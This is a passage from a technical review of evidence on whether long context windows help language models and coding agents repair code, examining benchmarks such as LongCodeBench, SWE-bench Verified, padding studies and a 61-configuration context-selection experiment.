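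Writing a diff mostly tests a model's ability to count lines. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026), a comparison of editing formats, found that models struggled to produce exact line numbers even when every line of code in the prompt was numbered. Sam-Bodden (2026) reports in *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* that seven of nine model-written diffs failed to apply during development. Sam-Bodden then had the model write pairs of old and new text, and used ordinary software to build the diff from them.

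Jiang and colleagues used that kind of search-and-replace format from the start. *Diff-XYZ* (2025), a benchmark on reading and writing diffs, found it the most effective format overall, especially for larger models. Small open models struggled with every format. A better format might therefore have fixed some of Raju's patches, but probably not all, and Raju and colleagues don't report how many failed because of formatting. A patch for a file that doesn't exist is harder to blame on the format, since the model had the right file in its prompt and named another one.

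*LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem on a larger scale. It has 600 repair tasks built from GitHub issues in Python projects, 100 at each of six prompt lengths. Every prompt contained the files that needed changing, padded to the target length with random files from the same repository. The models had to answer with a diff that included line numbers. The table gives the percentage of issues they solved.

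| Model | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 25 | 22 | 24 | 12 | 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29 | 19 | 15 | 3 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 11 | 6 | 5 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Raju and colleagues cite this benchmark in support, saying that the best closed model solved just 22%, but that figure is Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at 128,000 tokens only. Its score barely changed between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens, then dropped to 7% at a million. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell much earlier, by ten points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. Usable context evidently differed a great deal between models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's extended well past the length at which GPT-5-nano scored zero.

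Some of the decline may be due to harder bugs in the projects used for the longer prompts. The repository counts for the six lengths add up to the benchmark's total of 61, so the longer prompts apparently drew on different projects from the shorter ones. The test by Jiang and colleagues better isolates the effect of length, because they lengthened the prompts around the same target files.

Prompt length alone doesn't seem to explain GPT-4.1's low repair scores. The model solved 1% of the issues in the shortest prompts and 2% in the longest. On LongCodeBench's multiple-choice questions about how a repository works, however, it answered 80% correctly at a million tokens, the best result of any model at that length. Rando and colleagues suggest that newer models are specialising in particular kinds of task. Trouble with the diff format could also explain the gap between the two tasks, though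 nobody has checked.

Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved 50.8% of SWE-bench Verified for Jiang and colleagues, but never more than 25% in LongCodeBench. Test-based selection can't be the main reason for the gap, because the model reached 51% on Jiang and colleagues' 100-task sample without it. The remaining possible causes are the tasks, the patch format, the step-by-step instructions, and the order of the files, which Jiang and colleagues sorted by relevance, and none of these is window size. A single-prompt repair score is therefore weak evidence about long windows in general unless it is compared with the score from a shorter prompt.

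### How much text an agent holds at once

The rest of Raju's argument is about the length of agent runs. As an agent works, its harness adds each command and result to a conversation that the model rereads at every step. In the runs that Raju and colleagues measured, these conversations generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and they tended to be shorter in successful runs than in failed ones.

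Runs are also fairly short in other setups, though their length depends on the harness. CodeAct's runs averaged 77,700 tokens on the same benchmark, according to Jiang and colleagues. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) measured run lengths for two stronger models in mini-SWE-agent. The median run was 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, and the longest runs reached 200,000 and 173,000. GPT 5.6 Sol's window holds over a million tokens, so its longest run on the 500 tasks filled only about a sixth of it.

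The link between long runs and failure is much weaker evidence, because accumulated text might confuse the model, or hard issues might take longer and also fail more often. Raju and colleagues concede that they can't tell which. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) also found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% depending on the agent and the version of the benchmark, but it didn't separate easy tasks from hard ones either.

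*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) separated run length from task difficulty, using 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Within each agent's runs, failures tended to be longer than successes, but this comparison mixed easy tasks with hard ones. Among different agents on the same task, successes tended to be longer. Although better agents may just take more steps, the second comparison is enough to discard run length as evidence that long contexts cause failure. The agents that did well tended to read more before editing and test more afterwards, which makes a run longer.

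Their study also includes 12 tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needed a change of no more than ten lines in one file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in ten. In one task, Matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for high-density screens and keeps the original value in a separate attribute. Saving the figure stores the doubled value, so the resolution doubles again each time someone saves and reloads it. The developers' fix takes three lines. The agents had the relevant file open but did not understand how the parts of the program fitted together, and a bigger window does not by itself provide that understanding.

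Taking away an agent's long window is a better way to test whether the agent needs it, and Belcak and colleagues did roughly that. They limited the length of the conversation and, as it filled up, had the model write a brief for its own continuation, with the task, the current plan and any facts it would still need. The harness then started a new conversation from that brief. The model, tasks and tools stayed the same.

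| Limit on the conversation (tokens) | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own | 70.0% | 84.4% |
| 48,000 | 73.6% | 88.8% |
| 32,000 | 72.0% | 85.0% |
| 24,000 | 74.8% | 85.0% |
| 16,000 | 68.8% | 84.6% |

The small gains are probably not meaningful, because repeated runs of an identical setup can differ by a few points. More importantly, the scores stay roughly flat down to 16,000 tokens, a window smaller than many single source files. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, the tightest limit lowered scores by 2.0 points for Opus 4.5 and 1.6 points for GPT 5.6 Sol.

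This is the closest so far to a direct test of the window itself, and for agents on this kind of task the result goes against the claim. Because the model rereads the conversation at every step, Opus 4.5 processed about 880,000 input tokens per task without a limit, nearly all of it text that it had already seen. With the 24,000-token limit, it processed about 377,000. The result therefore does not mean that the agent read little code, only that it never had to hold much text at once.

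A small window can hurt an agent that has no way of removing or summarising old context. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, gave four open models windows of 32,000, 64,000, 96,000 and 128,000 tokens. In the plainest version of their harness, a run that outgrew the window ended with an error. Removing old tool output or summarising earlier steps helped mainly by preventing these errors, and helped less as the window grew. A large window and a good method of summarising are therefore partly substitutes. In the plain harness, a large window would have a clear advantage over a small one because more runs would have room to finish, but this wouldn't show that the models reasoned better across files.

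### Single prompts since 2025

All the whole-repository scores above come from older models. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results for single-prompt repair with the models released late this year, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. *SWE-Opt* (2026) compares single prompts with agents, but on making code faster rather than repairing it. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 50.8% therefore shows what the method achieved in 2025, and a current model might do far better. GPT 5.6 Sol's 84.4% as an agent gives some idea of how much models have improved, though how much of that score it would keep with a single prompt is unknown.

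The newest relevant result is from July 2026 and uses much shorter prompts. Sam-Bodden tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the developers had changed at least two files. Only 71 of the 500 tasks qualify, and one was excluded because its test environment was faulty. The model received the right files in one prompt and could not run anything. It resolved 19 of the 70 tasks (27.1%) when given the complete files, which averaged about 25,000 tokens, and 25 (35.7%) when given only the code to be edited and a few basics such as module-level statements, which came to about 6,900 tokens.

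Sam-Bodden does not claim that the trimmed version is better. The difference could be chance (p = 0.07), and the trimming revealed where to edit because it kept the functions the developers had changed. A second run of the trimmed version with identical settings resolved 23 tasks instead of 25, and six tasks changed outcome between the two runs. In another test, adding a short outline of the calls made by the edited functions raised the count from 23 to 26, which is also within the noise.

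Only 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, about one in seven, need changes in more than one file. This matters for interpreting every result on the benchmark, including the 38% and the 7%. The model may still have to read other files to get a single-file change right, as with the libgit2 parser. On the 71 multi-file tasks, a fairly recent model that was given the right files but could not run them failed about two times in three.

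## Input length and reasoning depth as separate causes of failure

A model can fail on long code because the input is long, or because the answer takes many steps that each depend on the one before. Length and the number of steps usually increase together, since a flaw that spans eight functions involves more code than a flaw in one. But the two causes need different remedies. If length is the cause, cutting the supplied context should help. If the dependent steps are the cause, the model will struggle even when given only those eight functions, and a larger window won't help much.

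Most long-prompt repair tests cannot separate the effects of input length and reasoning depth. For example, GPT-5-nano scored zero on 64,000-token prompts, but there was no short-prompt comparison. Separating the effects requires experiments that lengthen the prompt while keeping the number of reasoning steps fixed, or that add reasoning steps with little extra text.

### Where the flaw sits in the input

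In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues documented the best-known problem with long inputs, finding that models overlooked information in the middle more often than information at the beginning or end. Most later tests of this kind required the model to retrieve a fact hidden in filler text, which takes far less reasoning than finding a flaw in code.

Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, adapted the test to security flaws. For each of 15 vulnerable files, they put the flawed lines into a block of about 500 characters and moved that block through the file in 500-character steps. The rest of the file was other code from the same project, and the total size ranged from 4,000 to 25,000 characters. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, had to name the flawed line.

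The models tended to miss flaws near the end of the longer files, and position mattered more than file size. This differs from the pattern in *Lost in the Middle*, which would predict good results at the end. The misses also appeared at modest lengths. By Google's rule of thumb, 25,000 characters is about 6,000 tokens, less than 5% of GPT-4o's window.

Sovrano and colleagues suggest that models learned a shortcut from real code, where known flaws often occur in the first 10,000 characters of a file. The prompt may also have contributed, because it required a single line as the answer. A model that reported the first suspicious line it found would do well on early flaws and badly on late ones. The wrong answers clustered near the start of the longer files, which fits either explanation.

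Splitting files into smaller pieces raised recall by an average of 37% in relative terms. Some of that gain was expected, because each piece gives the model another chance to name the right line. False alarms also increased. All the models flagged a harmless database query as vulnerable when the code that made a user's input safe fell into a different piece. The best size also varied with the type of flaw. GPT-4o did best on path traversal (where input can lead a program to files outside the intended folder) with pieces of 6,500 characters, the largest tested, but did best on cross-site scripting with pieces of 500.

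In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Vulnerability Detection Under Variable Context Windows*, Lin and Mohaisen (2025) tested models on 140 Java files and found no significant link between input length and accuracy for GPT-4, Mistral or Mixtral, but did find one for many smaller models. However, every file was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been fully accurate at every length. They also ran most models with both a 2,048-token window and a larger one, but reported only whether each significance test passed, so the results don't show whether the larger window improved accuracy.

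### Adding text and nothing else

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems without changing what the model had to work out. They put the necessary facts at the start, the question at the end, and irrelevant essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word to check that it could still find them.

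Llama-3.1-8B passed the retrieval check on 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems padded to 30,000 tokens, the same number as without padding. Its accuracy on the problems still fell by 24.2%. Longer input can therefore make a model worse at using text that it can still find, even when the task itself is no harder.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, but scores still fell. Scores also fell when the blank space came first and the facts sat right next to the question, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral-7B, the other small open model. Finally, the researchers masked the padding so that the models couldn't attend to it. The only difference from the short version was then the distance between the facts and the question, and both models still lost accuracy on every task.

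On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, adding 30,000 masked tokens lowered Llama's score by 50 points, from 57.3% to 7.3%, while visible blank space lowered it by only 19.4 points. It is odd that invisible padding did more harm than visible padding, and masking may itself be an unfamiliar kind of input. Padding does seem to lower performance, but the size of the masked drop is a poor guide to how much a long code prompt would lower it.

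Larger models' scores fell less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points on HumanEval and Gemini 2.0 lost 1.8. (The published table lists identical figures for Claude on HumanEval and on a task that involves addition, so at least one of those rows is probably wrong.) These models are all old now, and each HumanEval problem requires only one short function, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle a patch.

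Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies out the relevant facts, then solves the problem from that copy alone. At about 26,000 tokens, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. The nearest equivalent in repair helped far less. Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini-1.5-Pro did only 1.2 points better when it wrote patches from six files it had picked itself than when it had the repository in one prompt. This suggests that length was not the only thing limiting Gemini's performance, though choosing whole files is much less precise than copying out the exact facts.

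### Too little practice at long distances

A model tracks each token's position in its input. If most of its training examples were short, it has had little training in relating tokens 30,000 positions apart. Du and colleagues favour this explanation because it would account for drops in performance that persist even when the input contains no distracting text.

The repair rate of NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models (December 2025) fell on prompts above 24,000 tokens. Training on longer prompts helped, and extending those prompts to 40,000 tokens helped less. The first gain is consistent with too little training on long prompts being part of the problem. The smaller second gain could mean that the models had already learned most of what they could from longer prompts, or that the bugs with the longest prompts were harder for other reasons.

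A model's design also affects how well it handles long input. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *CTX-Coder* that their vulnerability detector's F1 score fell by 5.01% as the code got longer, compared with 25% to 41.5% for other models. A drop that varies this much between models is hard to attribute to input length alone.

### Similar code as a distraction

Blank space is easy to ignore. Real repositories contain many functions that resemble the one that matters, like the callers of libgit2's packet parser.

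*Trace Gadgets* (2025) includes a test of input length alone, using code. Models had to predict what a function would return from prompts containing more and more unrelated functions. Accuracy fell, especially for the smaller models, even though the target function stayed the same and the task required no additional reasoning steps.

Extra material seems to do much more harm when it closely resembles the target. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), three models searched long lists of made-up strings. Scattering near-miss decoys through the lists cut each model's accuracy from at least 43% to 2% or less. When the decoys sat close together, the models could find the right region and reason within it. Scattered decoys also barely hurt the strongest models when the lists used words from natural text, presumably because the words' meanings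 helped the models tell them apart.

*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) likewise attributes most of the difficulty to answer options that are easy to confuse, although padding alone also lowered some models' performance. Code probably falls between the made-up strings and natural text, because good function names carry meaning but four callers of one parser can differ by a single missing check.

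### When extra text shortens the reasoning

Length can also cause failures that look like failures of reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. The models they examined identified the passages as irrelevant and went on to the problems. But all five models in the main test reasoned for less time, and their accuracy fell.

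| Model | Accuracy, problem alone | Accuracy after padding | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens after padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |

Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model's first candidate answer, when it normally checks its work. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished chains of reasoning from Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and let the model write them again. The model stopped reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no padding in the prompt, and in 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding.

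In the two models tested by difficulty, accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems. Input length and reasoning depth therefore aren't entirely separate causes. Extra text may do little harm to a simple repair but more to one that requires further checks, such as whether every caller can handle a new error code.

Telling the models to recheck everything recovered some of the lost accuracy. Gemma 4 31B rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the padding still in place and to 71.8% with it removed, close to its original 72.7%. Qwen3.5-27B recovered much less, reaching 69.3% without the padding. Training a small open model on padded examples brought its reasoning back to nearly its normal length, but padding still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training.

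These were mathematics problems with artificial padding. A coding agent's harness can make it run the tests regardless of its confidence, a safeguard the models here lacked.

### Counting the steps

To compare length with depth directly, someone has to measure depth. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, did so for 6,550 questions about documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They also measured how much evidence each question needed and how widely it was spread. If *L* is the length of the input, *S* the number of tokens of evidence, and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last, then:

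- scope = *S* / *L*
- dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

Suppose a 100,000-token prompt contains two relevant functions of 500 tokens each, with 49,500 tokens between them. The scope is 1%. The dispersion is the gap divided by the number of tokens outside the two functions, which is 49,500 / 99,000, or 0.5. If the functions were next to each other, the scope would be the same and the dispersion would be zero.

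Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps leading to the answer. In the libgit2 flaw, reading the parser and reading its caller count as one step, because neither depends on the other. Inferring from both that the pointer is still null is the second step.

Qin and colleagues then estimated how each property related to the scores of four models, holding the other properties fixed. The figures below compare a question at the 75th percentile of its task with one at the 25th.

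| Property | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Input length | −1.66 |
| Scope | −2.14 |
| Dispersion | −1.10 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 |

Depth and length were separately associated with failure, to about the same degree. Length also mattered more when the evidence was scattered. From shorter to longer inputs, performance fell by 2.01 points at high dispersion and 1.13 points at low dispersion. Qin and colleagues call the first a sharp decline and the second relatively stable, which is strong wording for a difference of 0.88 points. It remained uncertain whether length did more harm on questions that required deeper reasoning.

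The depth figures are rough. Two language models drew up the chains of reasoning and agreed on the depth in only 65.6% of cases, and errors of that kind tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is. The properties were also not assigned at random, so deep questions may be hard for reasons other than their depth. The four models tested, which include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are recent but not the strongest of late 2026, and they answered questions rather than repairing code.

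### Longer paths through a program

In *WITNESSGYM*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on a task closer to repair. They inserted bugs into six real Java projects, told each agent the type and location of the bug, and asked for a test that exposed it. The length comparison used 400 cases of one bug type, a faulty condition that sends valid input down the wrong branch or lets invalid input through.

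"Length" here is the number of different functions, from 1 to 150, that ran in the project's own test for that code. In half of the runs, the agent also received a record of those functions. The table shows how often two of the six agents succeeded.

| Functions executed | Codex with GPT-5.4, with record | Codex with GPT-5.4, without | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, with record | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, without |
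|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 80% | 80% | 76% | 72% |
| 41–70 | 76% | 72% | 68% | 64% |
| 71–120 | 64% | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| 121–150 | 52% | 48% | 40% | 40% |

The length of the initial prompt does not seem to explain this drop. In the runs shown in the columns without the record, the prompt did not get longer as the number of functions grew, yet Codex still fell by 32 points, slightly more than with the record. The agents did have to reconstruct more program behaviour: which objects to create, what state to put them in and which calls to make first. They probably also read more code in the longer cases, so text and dependencies still rose together.

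Qi and colleagues also varied the structure around the bug by making between one and ten changes that kept the faulty behaviour but routed it through helper functions, wrappers or nested data. Codex's score with the record fell from 80% after one change to 59% after ten. Each group contained the same mix of short and long execution paths, so path length can't explain the decline. The changes added some code, but it seems more likely that the extra links made the bug harder to expose.

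The agents wrote tests for ordinary bugs, not patches for vulnerabilities. A repair agent must understand much of the same path, but may be able to correct an inverted condition without knowing how to reach it.

### More repairs at a similar length

Another way to separate the two causes is to increase the number of dependent repairs and compare only runs with prompts of similar length. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from 26 working web applications and asked agents to restore them. An agent could use an intact copy of the application but couldn't read its code. The features formed chains. In a project-planning application, for example, a user has to create a board and a card before editing the card. Restoration depth is the number of removed features in a chain, and a run passed only if the whole chain worked.

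GPT-6 Astra restored every feature when given one at a time, but only 64% of chains of eight features. Claude Opus 5 fell from 96% to 32%, and the average across all nine models fell from 83.4% to 23.1%.

Deeper tasks also produced longer prompts. The median prompt at each step of a run grew from 47,500 tokens at depth one to 107,500 at depth eight. Even the latter is only about a tenth of GPT-6 Astra's window. To see whether the longer prompts explained the decline, Kim and colleagues grouped the runs by average prompt size and compared depths within each group.

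| Average prompt per step (tokens) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000–80,000 | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

The scores in each row fall by 31 to 58 points, but they should stay about level if longer prompts caused the whole decline. The scores also kept falling after depth four, when most of the growth in prompt size had already happened. This is good evidence that something other than length makes the deeper tasks hard.

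Prompt length may still contribute to failure. At most depths, runs with longer prompts did worse, and the three groups scored about the same only at depth eight. But a struggling agent also accumulates text, so the long prompts may result from the difficulty rather than cause it. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, longer prompts went with slightly better scores (a correlation of 0.11), much as Mehtiyev and Assunção found for ordinary bugs.

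The grouping has a weakness because prompt length depended on how the agents worked. At the same prompt length, an agent restoring eight features has less text per feature than an agent restoring one. Agents looked at the intact application about 35 times per feature at depth one and 8 times at depth eight. Some of the failures at "equal length" may therefore come from looking at the application too little.

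A deeper chain also has both more repairs and more links between them. If an agent restored each feature independently with a probability of 83.4%, it would restore eight in a row about 23% of the time (0.834⁸ ≈ 0.23). That is almost exactly the observed average, even without assuming that dependencies add difficulty. The strongest models fell further than independent repairs would predict. Opus 5's 96% success rate would give 72% over eight independent repairs, but it achieved 32%. The links may have made the work harder, or features late in a chain may be harder to restore.

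A fairer test would compare eight linked features with eight unrelated ones from the same application, at the same prompt length. *ProgramDistill* has no such tasks, since the features in each of its multi-feature tasks form a single chain. Separating the effect of the links from that of the number of features matters for vulnerability repair, where the patch is often one small edit that has to work with several dependencies. An agent repairing libgit2's parser would need to trace its callers, but it wouldn't have to write eight separate pieces of code correctly.

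## Sixty-one choices of context for one repair model

The choice of code in a repair prompt may matter as much as the amount. Sepidband and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5-mini the same 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with 61 different selections of context. The model had no tools. It received a GitHub issue and some code in a single prompt and had one attempt at a patch.

GPT-5-mini's context window stayed at 400,000 tokens throughout, but the experiment does test the main benefit people expect from a large window, being able to give the model more of the program than the file that needs fixing.

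### Files, functions and lines

Sepidband and colleagues varied the context at three levels. At the file level, the prompt contained one of the following:

- no code
- the faulty files, meaning those that the developers changed in their own fix
- the faulty files plus every file that imports them or that they import
- the faulty files plus others that a language model picked as relevant

At the function level, which also covered classes and global variables, the prompt could point out nothing, the faulty functions alone, those functions plus their callers and callees from a call graph, or those functions plus others that a model picked. At the line level, it could point out nothing, the lines the developers changed, those lines plus ten on either side, lines that a model picked, or a slice that ran in both directions from the changed lines but stayed inside the faulty files.

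Three selections of files, four function options and five line options make 60 combinations. The prompt with no code is the 61st.

Only the file-level options changed how much code the prompt contained. The prompt included the selected files in full, and the function and line options only listed places within them. Adding a caller from the call graph therefore meant pointing to a function that was already in the prompt. Detection experiments that paste in the code of callers and callees test something different, because they add code to the prompt.

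### What the faulty file is worth

The first four rows of the table come from prompts that pointed out no functions or lines.

| Code in the prompt | Average tokens of code | Tasks resolved | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Faulty files | 12,131 | 281 | 56.2% |
| Faulty files and files linked by imports | 96,237 | 297 | 59.4% |
| Faulty files and model-picked files | 58,273 | 303 | 60.6% |
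| The same, with model-picked functions and the faulty lines pointed out | 58,273 | 317 | 63.4% |

Most of the gain comes from seeing the faulty file at all. The 60 prompts with code all scored between 55.2% and 63.4%.

Some of that first jump is unsurprising, because a model can hardly edit a file it hasn't been shown. The 18 successes without code presumably came from files that GPT-5-mini had memorized in training, or from issues that quoted the code. The prompt also listed the faulty files as confirmed places to edit, so the model got the code and its location together. No configuration tested the two separately, for example by mixing the faulty file with ten others without saying which one to fix.

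The faulty files took up only about 3% of GPT-5-mini's window on average. A 32,000-token window would be enough for the typical task if the right file had already been found.

Adding more files helped a little. Each row of the table is a single run, so averages over all 20 combinations of function and line options are steadier. The average resolve rate was 58.2% with the faulty files alone, 59.1% with import-linked files and 60.9% with model-picked files. Model-picked files did better than the faulty files alone in 19 of 20 matched pairs. Sepidband and colleagues found both gains statistically significant, though import-linked files added less than a percentage point on average.

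The import rule also selected more code, but the 96,000-token average exaggerates the difference. For one task, the rule selected more than eight million tokens, too many for any prompt, and that task alone adds about 16,000 to the average. When a selection did not fit, a second model with a two-million-token window ranked the files and dropped the less relevant ones. With outliers removed, the averages were about 62,000 tokens for import-linked files and 50,000 for model-picked ones. The model's selections were still smaller and led to more repairs, so the relevance of the files mattered more than their volume.

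The file picker's prompt contained the issue, the path of every Python file in the repository, and the faulty files, functions and lines from the developers' fix, which a real system would not have. The picker therefore chose files related to a known fault, judging them by their paths without reading them. Sepidband and colleagues argue that using the true faulty files is realistic, because recent methods find them more than 90% of the time. They accept that the true functions and lines are an optimistic upper bound, but the file picker's prompt included those too. A picker given only the issue would probably do worse.

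### Gaps of a few tasks

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on this benchmark vary between runs of the same agent setup. They ran each setup ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of a setup differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points. At that level of noise, detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs of each setup.

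Sepidband and colleagues ran each configuration once. They argue that testing 61 configurations on the same tasks reduces the effect of randomness. That is reasonable for the file-level averages, each based on 20 runs, but not for ranking individual combinations. Within each selection of files, the 20 scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.5 points, about what Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest for 20 reruns of the same prompt. GPT-5-mini's scores may vary less than those of their agents, since a single prompt leaves fewer chances for runs to diverge. Even so, most of the differences between function and line options are too small to trust.

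The highest score, 63.4%, may also be due to chance. It is 2.5 points above the average for model-picked files, roughly the margin that chance alone would give the best of 20 identical runs. The combination that produced it may be the best, but another could easily score higher in a repeat.

The tests also misjudge some patches. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. Tests also accept wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three repair systems in which an average of 7.8% of test-passing patches were wrong. These errors affect every configuration, so they distort comparisons less than absolute rates, but a gap of six tasks is still small relative to them.

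### Pointing out callers and lines

Pointing out the faulty functions raised the average resolve rate from 58.1% to 59.9%. Adding their callers and callees from the call graph gave 59.5%. The call graph did better than the faulty functions alone in 4 of 15 matched pairs and worse in 10, but Sepidband and colleagues found no significant difference. Using functions picked by a model gave 60.1%, which was significantly better than the call graph but not the faulty functions alone.

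This is weak evidence against supplying callers and callees, because the experiment never tested their code separately from the files around it. The call graph may also have missed many functions. It found an average of 6.5 functions in the faulty files alone, but 3.0 in the model-picked selection, which includes those files. Searching more code should not find fewer functions, unless the published counts cover different things.

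The choice of lines made even less difference. Compared with pointing out no lines, the model solved an average of 0.8 fewer tasks out of 500 with the exact faulty lines, 3.1 fewer with the ten-line margins and 3.5 fewer with the slices, but 1.1 more with model-picked lines. Sepidband and colleagues conclude that expanding the line context often harms repair. But they found no significant difference between the exact lines and any of the expanded versions, so it would be safer to say that expanding it rarely helps.

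### When more context made things worse

Sepidband and colleagues compared 177 matched pairs of configurations and report that additional context reduced performance in 61. That count mixes two kinds of comparison. In 71 of the 177 pairs, the configurations choose context in different ways, such as a slice and a ten-line margin, and neither is simply a larger version of the other. The other 106 pairs do add context, and their results can be read from the published scores.

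| What the prompt added | Resolved more tasks | Same | Resolved fewer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| More files | 32 | 1 | 7 |
| More functions pointed out | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| More lines pointed out | 14 | 0 | 22 |

More context did worse in 44 of 106 pairs. In the other 17 of the 61 cases, the method the researchers expected to win lost. Only the top row involves extra code, and the result was worse in 7 of its 40 pairs, in two of them by a single task. The other rows cover pointing the model to more places, which helped about as often as it hurt for functions and hurt more often than it helped for lines.

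Extra code can mislead a model. In one task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, substituting a value into an expression raised an error because the function `Mod.eval` called a library function, `gcd`, which could not handle piecewise expressions. With import-linked files, GPT-5-mini correctly edited `Mod.eval` to catch the error and continue with a common divisor of one. With model-picked files, the prompt also contained the library file `polytools.py`. The model treated the symptom as a fault in the library and changed how that file raises errors, and the patch failed.

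The prompt had named the caller's file as the confirmed place to edit, but the model still edited code elsewhere. In libgit2, by contrast, the maintainers were right to change the callee. Including both the caller and the callee in the context does not show which one needs to change. Sepidband and colleagues classify the SymPy case as "excessive context", but it compares two expanded selections, and the successful one came from the rule that usually adds more code.

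Pointing out more functions can also change what a model treats as correct behavior. SymPy once computed the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) as 1 because it ignored the third coordinate. The correct distance is √5, with the missing coordinate treated as zero. GPT-5-mini fixed the bug this way when the prompt pointed out only the faulty functions. When the prompt also pointed out related code for two- and three-dimensional points, the model treated mixed dimensions as a mistake and made the program raise an error.

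In a Django task, extra files led the model to rewrite a larger block than necessary and break its indentation. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app repairs, reports similar over-editing when models received whole faulty files. The effect was clearest for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 Coder, whose resolve rates fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote much larger patches, but its resolve rate did not fall.

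Other tasks needed the extra code. In one, Django's `in_bulk()` method rejected some fields whose uniqueness came from a separate constraint. With only the faulty file, GPT-5-mini wrote its own incomplete check. When it also had the import-linked files, it correctly used an existing Django property, `total_unique_constraints`, which lists the relevant constraints. Cross-file dependencies like this are an argument for large windows, although an import link was enough to find this one without the whole repository.

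Sepidband and colleagues suggest trying several contexts for each bug, since different configurations solved different tasks. Repeating one configuration would also solve different tasks on different attempts. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, resolved 63.5% of tasks per attempt on average but 76.2% in at least one of five identical attempts. A mixture of contexts would be worth using only if it improved results more than repetition does. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, points out that studies of fault location generally don't include repeated attempts as a control. In Jha's experiment on short programs, starting again from scratch succeeded in 10.1% of attempts, compared with 4.4% for rewriting only the lines that the tests implicated.

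### The same information for a model with tools

GPT-5-mini depended on the supplied files because it had no way to open any others. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) tested agents that could search the repository, giving them suspected fault locations from six prediction methods. The agents used three newer small models. Across 18 comparisons on Python and Java bugs, the predictions changed the resolve rate by −4.45 to +0.40 points, and 17 of them lowered it. None of the 18 changes was significant after correction for multiple tests.

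In at least 96.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agents opened a file that the developers had changed, even without a predicted location. Predicted locations helped them find such a file sooner but made little difference to whether they found one. The huge gap between giving a model no file and giving it the faulty file is therefore specific to a model that can't search for files itself.

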